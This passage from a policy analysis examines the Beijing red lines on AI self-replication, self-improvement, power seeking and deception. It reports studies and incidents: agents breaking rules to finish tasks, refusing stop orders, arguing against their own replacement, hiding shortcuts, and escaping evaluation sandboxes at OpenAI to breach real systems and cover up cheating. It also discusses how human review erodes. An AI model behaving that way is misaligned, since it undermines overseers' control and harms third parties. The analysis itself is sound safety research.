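Palisade's researchers made their targets easy to attack, giving each one a single planted weakness and no defences, and they told the system where to find it. Outside the test, a system would have to look for a reachable, poorly protected computer with chips powerful enough to run it, and few computers on the internet qualify. Air and colleagues think that finding one is probably the main obstacle. A model would also have to move a very large file, about 119 gigabytes for the biggest Qwen model in the test, without anyone noticing. Outside experts stressed this difficulty. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely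 theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks were the more realistic worry.

Air and colleagues reply that defenders are slow. One copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to discover an intruder. If each copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded a third of the time, there would be about a thousand copies after a day, as long as suitable machines did not run out. The argument depends mainly on whether enough suitable machines are available, which is becoming more likely as capable models shrink and more businesses buy chips that can run them.

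To survive as well as spread, a population of copies would need to pay for or steal computing power month after month, repair itself when software changes, and adapt once defenders learned what to look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by an international group of researchers, treats the replication experiments as evidence about component abilities, but not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found in February that the systems of the time could not combine these abilities over long periods in real environments. That report predates an incident in which agents at OpenAI compromised research infrastructure, which the newsletter Turing Post reported in September.

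No responsible laboratory can test self-replication under fully realistic conditions, because that would mean releasing a self-copying system on the internet to see whether anyone could stop it. Uuk and colleagues point out that this limits how good the evidence can get for the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence may remain weak even when the ability is real.

The Fudan claim fits the wording of the red line better than its critics allow, because some open-weight systems can copy themselves without help once they reach a suitable machine, and the line doesn't require the copies to survive. Nobody has shown a population of systems that people cannot shut down, which is the danger that made copying worth forbidding. Meanwhile, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed replication from the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards under its safety policy, and OpenAI has moved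 it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### How much of AI research AI now does

Favaro and Clark, who both work at Anthropic, report in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. They write that a person still has to supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer the method, and that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. They define recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and say Anthropic is "not there yet".

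The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. An eightfold increase may include more abandoned experiments and longer programs, and it does not mean that models improve eight times as fast. The Google figures cited by Huxiu are more informative because they also cover human supervision. AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes went through with little human interaction.

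Measurements from outside the companies focus on what AI can do more than on how much of the work it has taken over. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 the best models could almost never complete software tasks that take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. Favaro and Clark cite METR measurements showing that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours in early 2026. The institute's November 2026 primer gives the clearest independent account of how people and AI divide the work. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

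Experts at a July 2025 workshop did not reach agreement on how far companies could automate AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Turing Post reports that OpenAI has said it cannot assume safety work will keep up.

### From approving a run to approving a budget

Someone at each company decided to let AI do this work, and someone pays for the chips, so all of it has human approval. Whether it respects the red line depends on what a person has to approve, and the signatories' only guidance is that the approval must be "explicit".

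If a researcher reads and approves every training run, the condition is clearly met. If she approves a project, such as making the next model better at mathematics, the system may choose hundreds of runs that she never sees. If an executive approves only a budget, the approval explicitly covers the money but not what the system will build with it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* makes a good argument for approving replication in advance. It proposes that lawmakers and companies write the rules beforehand, because AI agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide each case. Every copy would need an entry in a register, and an unregistered copy could not act. The rules would also cap a group of agents as a whole, so that splitting into more copies would not raise the limit. This is sensible for copying, which takes minutes, but less persuasive for self-improvement, since a large training run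 takes weeks or months and a company has time to ask a person before it starts. Small experiments fall in between, and the approval requirement is most likely to weaken there.

Suppose an AI company asks a researcher, Lin, to approve the experiments that its model proposes for improving the next model. In January the model proposes ten a week. Lin spends four hours on each, reads the code and turns down two or three. By April it proposes a hundred a week, which leaves her 24 minutes for each, so she reads the model's summaries instead of the code. By July it proposes a thousand a week, which would leave her less than two and a half minutes for each, so her manager asks her to approve projects instead. With twenty projects of about fifty experiments each, she has two hours for each decision, but the model now picks the experiments within a project and decides which results to follow up.

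In October the company adds an automatic reviewer, another instance of the same model, to save her time. It passes routine projects and sends her the unusual ones, about one a week. By the next January the projects overlap so much that a list of them would mean little, and the chief executive approves a quarterly allowance of computing power for building the successor. The model trains the successor within the allowance.

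Nobody at this company decided that the model should improve itself without human approval, and each change was reasonable when it was made. Reviewing a project for two hours probably catches more than glancing at an experiment for two minutes. October is a better answer for when the company crossed the line than April, when Lin began to rely on the model's account of its own work. From October on, a change could reach the successor without being reviewed by anyone who could refuse it. The chief executive's signature in January came too late to restore that check.

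Cost pushes companies along this path. In one study that Huxiu cites, checking whether a change had helped took 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement, so it is the obvious place to save. Uuk and colleagues call the result passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI because of competition or trust until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The Shanghai service test shows a small version of this, because the operators had approved a goal and most of the models decided for themselves that it called for more instances.

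An inspector could measure some of this if companies recorded how often their reviewers reject proposals and added a few deliberately faulty ones to the queue each month, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners. A reviewer who approves all the faulty proposals is not really reviewing them. The Beijing statement doesn't require such checks, but they would fit its call for methods to test the red lines.

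### Whose approval

Even a perfectly enforced approval requirement would leave a gap, because the red line does not specify which human must approve. If a criminal tells an open-weight model to spread across other people's computers without the owners' consent, the criminal's approval counts as much as anyone's under the wording. The model would still violate the red line if it could have spread without being told to.

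The Venice statement asks developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. On the looser reading of the line on self-improvement, a model can help build its successor as long as it cannot start a training run until the chief executive approves. The authorities would then have no ground for objecting, even if the company were using the method to pull ahead of every rival. The developer would not have to consult its board, its regulator or the public about whether to build the successor.

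## Power seeking by AI systems

The power-seeking red line is the shortest on the Beijing list: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The signatories did not define power in the text IDAIS published, and the word "unduly" shows that they meant to allow some increases.

### What the words cover

An AI system's power comes from what it can use and whom it can persuade. An AI agent gains power when it obtains a password, administrator rights on a server, money to spend or more chips to run on. It gains influence when people start to act on its advice. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. By that definition, access to a bank account gives an agent much more power than the password to a photo archive, because money serves more purposes.

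In the red line on power seeking, "its" could refer to one running copy, to the model behind all the copies, or to a developer's whole family of models. Suppose a scheduling assistant persuades each of 10,000 companies to let it read all their email. Each copy sees only one company's messages, but the model now has access to the email of 10,000 companies, and an inspector who checked one copy at a time would miss that. Reading "its" as the model behind all the copies better fits the signatories' aim of preventing loss of control, because people might need to correct or withdraw every copy at once.

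The red line on power seeking applies only when an AI system acts to increase its own power. It does not cover a government putting a system in charge of the electricity grid, because the system gains power without acting. The literal wording also leaves out an agent that gains power for its principal.

"Unduly" could mean more than the task needs or more than anyone has allowed, and researchers have used both standards. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) counts an agent as power-seeking when it takes more access or resources than the minimum its task requires. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly tests for breaches of a stated rule, such as running a job on an account the agent has no permission to use.

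Judging an AI agent by what its task needs can give a different result from judging it by what people have allowed. An agent that breaks a rule because it can't finish its work otherwise may take only what the task needs, but it does so without permission. Another agent might have permission to use a hundred processors and occupy all of them for a job that needs two. A regulator could treat either kind of excess as undue, but then the second agent, which is merely wasteful, would cross a red line meant for catastrophic dangers. The rule therefore also has to take into account how much the agent's power increases.

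### Why a system might seek power nobody asked it to seek

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. Their claim, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals will tend to share the same instrumental goals, meaning goals worth pursuing for the sake of something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrows an illustration from Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A system that plans well enough will find that being switched off would prevent the coffee from arriving, even if it does not fear death.

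Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could have a reason to acquire more and more computers and to remove people who might interfere.

Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, turned the idea into a six-step argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. The argument is that (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to use; (4) some of the faulty agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until humanity as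 a whole has lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The Beijing line is aimed at the fourth step.

Hinton made a similar case publicly on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, in a speech to the city's World AI Conference (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will want more control to achieve those goals. He did not expect an off switch to solve the problem, because the systems would persuade their operators not to use it, as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who has to be sure it won't kill them when it grows up.

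Hinton spoke of what agents "will" want, but researchers still disagree about how likely this is, and much of their disagreement concerns one theorem.

### The theorem

Turner and colleagues studied a simplified world made up of separate states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward, which is just a number. An optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward in total. Reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step. Their formula for the power an agent has in state *s* is:

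POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many possible reward functions, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns a total over many steps into an average per step. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well under many different goals.

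Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path is a corridor that leads to a single end state, A. The right path is a hall with doors to three end states, B, C and D. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The corridor and the hall give no reward. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

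An agent that moves from the corridor to a state with reward *r* earns γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* and so on, which adds up to γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction in the formula leaves *r*. POWER in this example is therefore the expected reward of the best end state the agent can still reach. From the corridor the agent can reach only one end state, whose reward is a random number between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/2. From the hall it can choose the best of three. The chance that all three rewards are below some value *x* is *x*³, so the best of them has the probability density 3*x*². Its average is the integral of *x* × 3*x*² from 0 to 1, which is 3/4.

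At the fork, the agent heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, and three of them are on the right. If A, the end state on the left, stands for being switched off, an agent with a randomly chosen goal therefore avoids being switched off 75% of the time, even though nothing in the model gives it a wish to survive. If the hall on the right had 99 doors instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

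The result does not depend on uniform random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. When they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. It follows that in many environments, agents that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

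Real systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power does not require optimal behaviour. It also appears in many decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the goal, can direct them towards different outcomes.

### Objections to the theorem

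AI developers do not assign rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner has since become more critical of the paper. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about aligning AI, and he says the paper wrongly treated reward as the goal a trained system pursues. In training, a reward signal adjusts the system's parameters, and the resulting system need not pursue reward.

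Thorstad objects to counting shuffled goals at all. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rankings that favor crime without making any of them more likely.

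His other main objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the fork example, replacing A with ten sleeping rooms, each with its own random reward, would raise the share of agents that go left from 25% to 77% (10 out of 13). Either developers have an easy fix, or an intelligent agent would recognise that the rooms are much the same, and the number of states would then be a poor guide to whether it avoids shutdown. This is a serious problem for the theorem, because the number of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

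Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and being willing to do anything to get it. He would find more money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get power, and he finds no good argument that ordinary mistakes in training would produce them. This weakens Carlsmith's argument more than it weakens the Beijing red line, which would be worth having even if AI agents only sometimes took access they shouldn't have.

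In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are chosen at random, and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

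Keeping options open is also different from staying alive. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so she will probably play. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow on one point, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

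### Replies

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar respond to the objection about random goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent that has learned a goal in training and then faces a new situation in which it could be shut down. Many goals would have earned the same rewards in training but differ over situations the agent never met there. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to would not change its training results. Since the agent can collect the second reward repeatedly, more of these goals favour avoiding shutdown than accepting it. Only what training left open is treated as random, which is much more realistic than drawing a whole goal at random. The argument still assumes that the agent has a goal of this kind, and Turner doubts that the argument applies to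 large language models.

Tarsney's paper is a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the same critique. He uses a more general model, in which an agent makes a series of choices and may have any preferences over the final outcomes. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "at least an element of truth". But its predictions are limited, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent choosing between a large budget and access to a medical database might reasonably prefer either one. The idea is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

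If Tarsney is right, a system could behave well in every small test and still seek power when the opportunity was large enough. As with self-replication, researchers can safely run only small tests.

### What tests have found

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven routine computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running within its budget. Each job had an official method and a shortcut that broke the rules. In the budget job, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models were responsible for about two thirds of these. When the researchers blocked the official method, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling a model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models broke rules mainly when they had no other way to finish, which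 suggests they did so more to complete the task than from a general tendency to gather power.

Azarm and colleagues gave seven models control of a Linux server for ten tasks in a row, and repeated this under four conditions for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 cases of possible power seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. Threatening to terminate a model whose test results fell below 70% did not increase the rate of power seeking, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. During some tasks, the researchers also ordered the model to stop work because of a security incident, using a code from its original instructions.

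| Model | Power seeking, corrected rate | Resisting the stop order, average score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The low rates in the middle column exclude refusals to stop, which the researchers scored separately even though their definition of power seeking includes resisting termination. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most orders to stop as attempted trickery because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation. Such suspicion helps protect a system from hackers, so the refusals are not clear evidence of a desire for control, but they would still obstruct an operator who needed to stop the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate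 of power seeking, but the explanation is more innocent, since the model often started on later tasks in the queue before anyone assigned them.

A 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues attracted attention because some models kept working on a list of questions after a warning that the next request would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite follow-up work that traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

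Uuk and colleagues reviewed two other studies and found weak evidence of self-preservation. In one of them, 16 models faced an acute crisis in which harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal, so the models may just have been solving the immediate problem. Neither study tested quieter strategies, such as gathering resources over a long period. The Azarm tests were also short, with at most 25 turns per task, and the newest model tested dates from February 2026. These results show that undue power seeking is uncommon in routine work, but they provide little evidence about long-running agents with real authority.

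### Three cases

#### Buying extra computing time

A hospital gives an AI agent $500 for computing to analyse a set of scans. If the agent spends $450, its resources have grown, but with permission and for the task. If it goes over budget and charges another $80 to a stored credit card, the increase is undue because nobody approved it. The hospital should correct this, but the extra capacity lasts only until the job is done, so the case is too minor for an international red line. Buying a year's subscription this way would be more serious because the agent would still have the extra capacity after finishing the scans.

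*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that ROME, an agent developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden route out of its system. These actions meet both tests of "unduly", since ROME had no permission to take them and its task did not require them. Whether they crossed the Beijing red line still depends on how much power the signatories would consider too much.

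#### Keeping unneeded access

Suppose an administrator gives an agent full rights over a mail server on Monday to make a repair. The agent finishes that afternoon but still has the rights on Friday. It has kept options open, as the theorem predicts, but the Beijing wording does not cover this case because the agent has taken no further action and its power has not increased since Monday.

The red line clearly covers one of the examples Azarm and colleagues give, in which an agent setting up secure logins also adds its own key to the administrator's account so that it can return at any time. The other case is easy to bring under the line in practice. If access rights expire automatically when a task ends, an agent can keep them only by renewing them, and an inspector can look for the renewal.

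#### Arguing against its own replacement

When a company asks the AI model it uses whether to replace it with a newer one, the model may advise against the change because switching has real costs, or because it is biased toward preserving itself. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this bias. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 upgrade decisions, each of them twice with the same performance figures. In one version the model was the system already in use, and in the other it was the proposed replacement. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one.

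Most of the models did this more than 40% of the time. A model that answered at random would do so 25% of the time, so the lower scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. Models often invented switching costs when they were the system in use and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two systems performed almost equally well, and it shrank when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model. Some of the bias may be role-play, since the prompt assigns the model a side and a model that follows its role will argue for it.

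The advice would mislead the company whatever its cause. But the Beijing red line on power seeking covers this case poorly too, because a model that argues successfully for its own survival keeps its influence without gaining more. The company can protect itself by asking the question in both roles, or by asking a model that has no stake in the answer.

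## Deception and the loss of human control

The Beijing red line on deception applies only to a system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross "any of the preceding red lines", which cover replication and self-improvement, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. A model that invents switching costs to argue against its own replacement misleads the company that uses it, but does not cross this line.

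### What counts as deception

This wording excludes most lies. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy or writes propaganda does not cross the line, which applies only when the people misled are designers or regulators. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model is neither, so the model could hide its hacking skills from the bank without crossing the line, as long as its developer and the regulators knew about them.

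A system could hide an ability by underperforming on purpose. It could also hide a tendency by behaving well only when someone is watching, so a tester who measured all of its abilities correctly could still be wrong about how it would use them.

The verb "cause" does not require intent, so nobody has to prove what a model meant to do. A model that behaves better in tests only because tests look different from ordinary work still causes its designers to misunderstand it. Read literally, the line also covers a model that cheats on a hacking test and so looks more dangerous than it is, because it misleads its designers about its ability to cross the cyberattack line. The signatories probably didn't have that case in mind.

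Because the wording is "designers or regulators", misleading either group is enough to cross the line. If a developer trains a model to fail a regulator's hacking test, the system crosses the line even though it is doing what its developer wants. A hidden loyalty to one person would count only if it changed the system's likelihood or ability to cross one of the other four lines.

"Consistently" is the hardest word to apply, because a system that auditors catch has not misled them every time, and they would have no reason to suspect one that had. Testers can get around this problem only by setting a test whose answer someone already knows. For example, one team could train a model to have a secret ability, and other teams could try to find it. If ten teams failed, that would be good evidence that a model of this kind can mislead its testers consistently.

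### Why the other lines depend on it

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can carry out a damaging cyberattack alone. The regulator's test detects this ability nine times out of ten if the model does its best, and it never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability. The test would catch 90 of them, and the other 10 would pass along with the 900 that lack it. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of having the ability, or about 1.1%.

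If every model with the ability can hide it, all 1,000 pass and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous stays at 10%. The regulator has learned nothing from the test but may feel reassured. If only half of them can hide it, 55 of the 955 models that pass are dangerous, which is 5.8%. The test loses much of its value even when only some dangerous models can hide the ability.

Hidden tendencies most undermine the red line on power seeking, because it forbids conduct and testers have to infer how a system will behave from what it did while they watched. The red line on self-improvement has a similar weakness wherever reviewers rely on a model's own summaries of its experiments. Safety cases based on misleading tests would contain the same errors.

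The deception line covers only misunderstandings about the lines before it, so it does not cover a system that misleads testers about its ability to deceive. A system that can mislead testers about its hacking ability can probably do this too. Testers therefore need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as logs of what it did on real machines or measurements of its internal computations. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua's security studies centre, makes a similar point about inspections between rival states. Dong argues that checks on AI must be as adversarial as those in arms control, but must be repeated because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

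### From a future risk to a present one

Deception became the main subject at the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025. The signatories claimed that some systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. This claim is more urgent than the Beijing red line, and also broader, because it would cover a model that openly switched off a monitoring program without deceiving anyone.

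The signatories still treated AI's escape from human control as a future risk. Concordia AI also quotes their warning that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control".

One success can prove a capability, but to establish a propensity, researchers have to know how often the behaviour happens when nobody has set the system up to do it. The organisers' summary on IDAIS's site mentions "several examples and case studies" without identifying them. Shanghai AI Laboratory published milder results that month, placing most of the 18 models it tested in its green zone for strategic deception and scheming, several reasoning models in the yellow zone and none in the red.

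Some researchers doubt that such tests measure a propensity at all. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique by Summerfield, Luettgau and others that Uuk and colleagues cite, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1970s, researchers were too quick to see sentences in the apes' gestures. The comparison is a fair warning about individual transcripts in which a model seems to plot, but it applies less when an agent actually breaks into a computer, however one describes its motives.

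The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, meaning rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), and monitoring before and after release. They also asked for global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Finally, they called for investment in systems that are safe by design, rather than made safer after they are built.

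According to IDAIS, the requested red lines would cover actions that AI must never take, and Concordia calls them "behavioral". Three of the five Beijing lines, including the one on deception, instead forbid abilities. A rule about actions would let a security firm use a hacking agent, as long as it attacked only clients who had agreed. But an inspector could no longer clear a system once, before release, and would have to monitor it for as long as it ran. To enforce a rule against deception, the inspector would have to catch the system deceiving someone.

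Safe design would reduce the need to detect dangerous behaviour, but it also has limits. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that even well-aligned systems would sometimes malfunction. They therefore recommend limiting a system's permissions and planning for emergencies, whatever its design.

### Evidence since Shanghai

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the evidence from tests, but it does not show that models hide dangerous abilities during them, since a model may notice a test and behave no differently.

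In October 2026 Google described a training error that applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly and far more often took them without mentioning them. So training can produce unintended concealment by punishing disclosure. But the model was hiding shortcuts in its tasks, which the Beijing red lines do not cover, and Google discovered the concealment. In separate tests, a Gemini model did not sabotage safety monitoring when given the chance.

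METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models the same month. METR's best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models lacked the necessary abilities. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review is not evidence that any model deceived its makers, but it shows why the red line on deception is important, because a judgement based on what models cannot do depends on accurate tests of their abilities.

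#### Agents outside their test environments

The most serious incident happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it from a September brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

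Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. Once the evaluations restarted, the agents built a new board within days.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening, repeated until the goal is met. This loop helps explain what went wrong at OpenAI. Sensing partly worked, because engineers saw the traffic, but deciding took about two months because nobody understood what the traffic meant. The first intervention failed because it removed the agents' message board but not their ability to make another.

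After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The behaviour was rare, at roughly one case in 35,000 transcripts, but Anthropic found the cases only when it went looking for them, which is more worrying. In August, according to Dong, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations, with no known harm.

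These incidents are better evidence than an artificial test, because the agents reached computers that nobody meant them to reach. But many of the agents were taking hacking tests, where breaking in is the assignment, and they may have ignored the limits of the task without having any aim of their own.

At a UN meeting in September, Bengio said that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). The OpenAI agents clearly had the environment and much of the ability, but the evidence about their goals is weaker. Bengio added that if abilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some systems will almost certainly be able to get through people's defences.

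The OpenAI incident probably comes closest to the power-seeking line, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. They also attacked real systems on their own, but Rosenbacke and colleagues mention no losses in their summary on the scale that the cyberattack line requires. Hiding the cheating was deception, but it concerned a test result, and the audit uncovered it. It would be relevant to the deception line only if the test measured one of the four forbidden behaviours, as a hacking test might.

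Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that counts it as loss of control when a system operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals other than those its operators intended. The OpenAI agents would easily meet that definition. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the Shanghai signatories spoke of systems "outside of anyone's control" that pose catastrophic and existential risks. The OpenAI agents meet neither of these definitions, because people stopped them.

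Stix and colleagues warn that a loose definition of loss of control leads to false alarms, while disagreement about the term makes early warnings harder to recognise. They propose grading events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to contain. "Deviation" covers events that are relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to end, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The OpenAI incident fits the lowest grade, deviation, but the UN panel concluded that stopping the agents involved offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable ones.

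### Three meanings of human control

None of these definitions specifies whose control is at stake. "Human control" can mean that someone, no matter who, can stop the system, that the system's principal can stop it, or that people in general keep the power to decide how they live and who governs them.

Some people can lose control of an AI system while others can still stop it. If a hospital's purchasing agent keeps ordering supplies after the hospital tells it to stop, the hospital has lost control, but the cloud company that hosts the agent can still cut off its server. A gang that runs a stolen model on its own machines is the model's principal and can switch it off at any time, although the developer no longer can. If a government hands welfare decisions to an obedient system and abolishes appeals, ministers can still stop the system, but the people whose benefits it cuts have lost any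 say.

The signatories never distinguished these meanings in the available wording, and they moved between them. The quotation for London comes from Tsinghua IIIS's summary.

| Statement | Wording | Whose control |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | AI "may escape human control altogether" | Any human's |
| Beijing 2024 | "misuse and loss of control" | Not specified |
| Venice 2024 | "Loss of human control or malicious use" | Not specified |
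| Shanghai 2025 | "outside of anyone's control" | Any human's |
| Shanghai 2025 | undermining "their creators' safety and control efforts" | The developer's |
| London 2026 | "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems" | Not specified |

Elsewhere in the Beijing text, the signatories asked for "human approval" of self-copying, which any human could give, and for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This suggests they wanted someone, and governments in particular, to be able to stop a dangerous system. In Venice, the signatories listed malicious use separately from loss of human control, so a system that obeys a malicious person presumably counts as under human control. The Shanghai term "creators" comes closest to meaning the principal, but only while the developer is training and testing the system. Once a customer is running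 it, the customer is also a principal and may want something the developer does not.

None of the wording in the table clearly refers to the power of people in general to make decisions. The Ditchley sentence on aligned systems that could "disempower existing institutions" comes closest, but it does not use the word "control". Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment from their grades because it is too uncertain.

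The word "can" is also ambiguous. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, where people are able to monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. In May 2026 OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down, but the people who could have ordered it did not know they needed to. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that organisations give control away gradually, by delegating one task after another, as Lin's company did with its experiments.

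The rules that developers write for their own models mostly concern obedience to those in charge. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the shutdown rule the right one for the machine, but point out that it leaves open who should have the power to shut it down.

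### "Under human control" in Chinese official language

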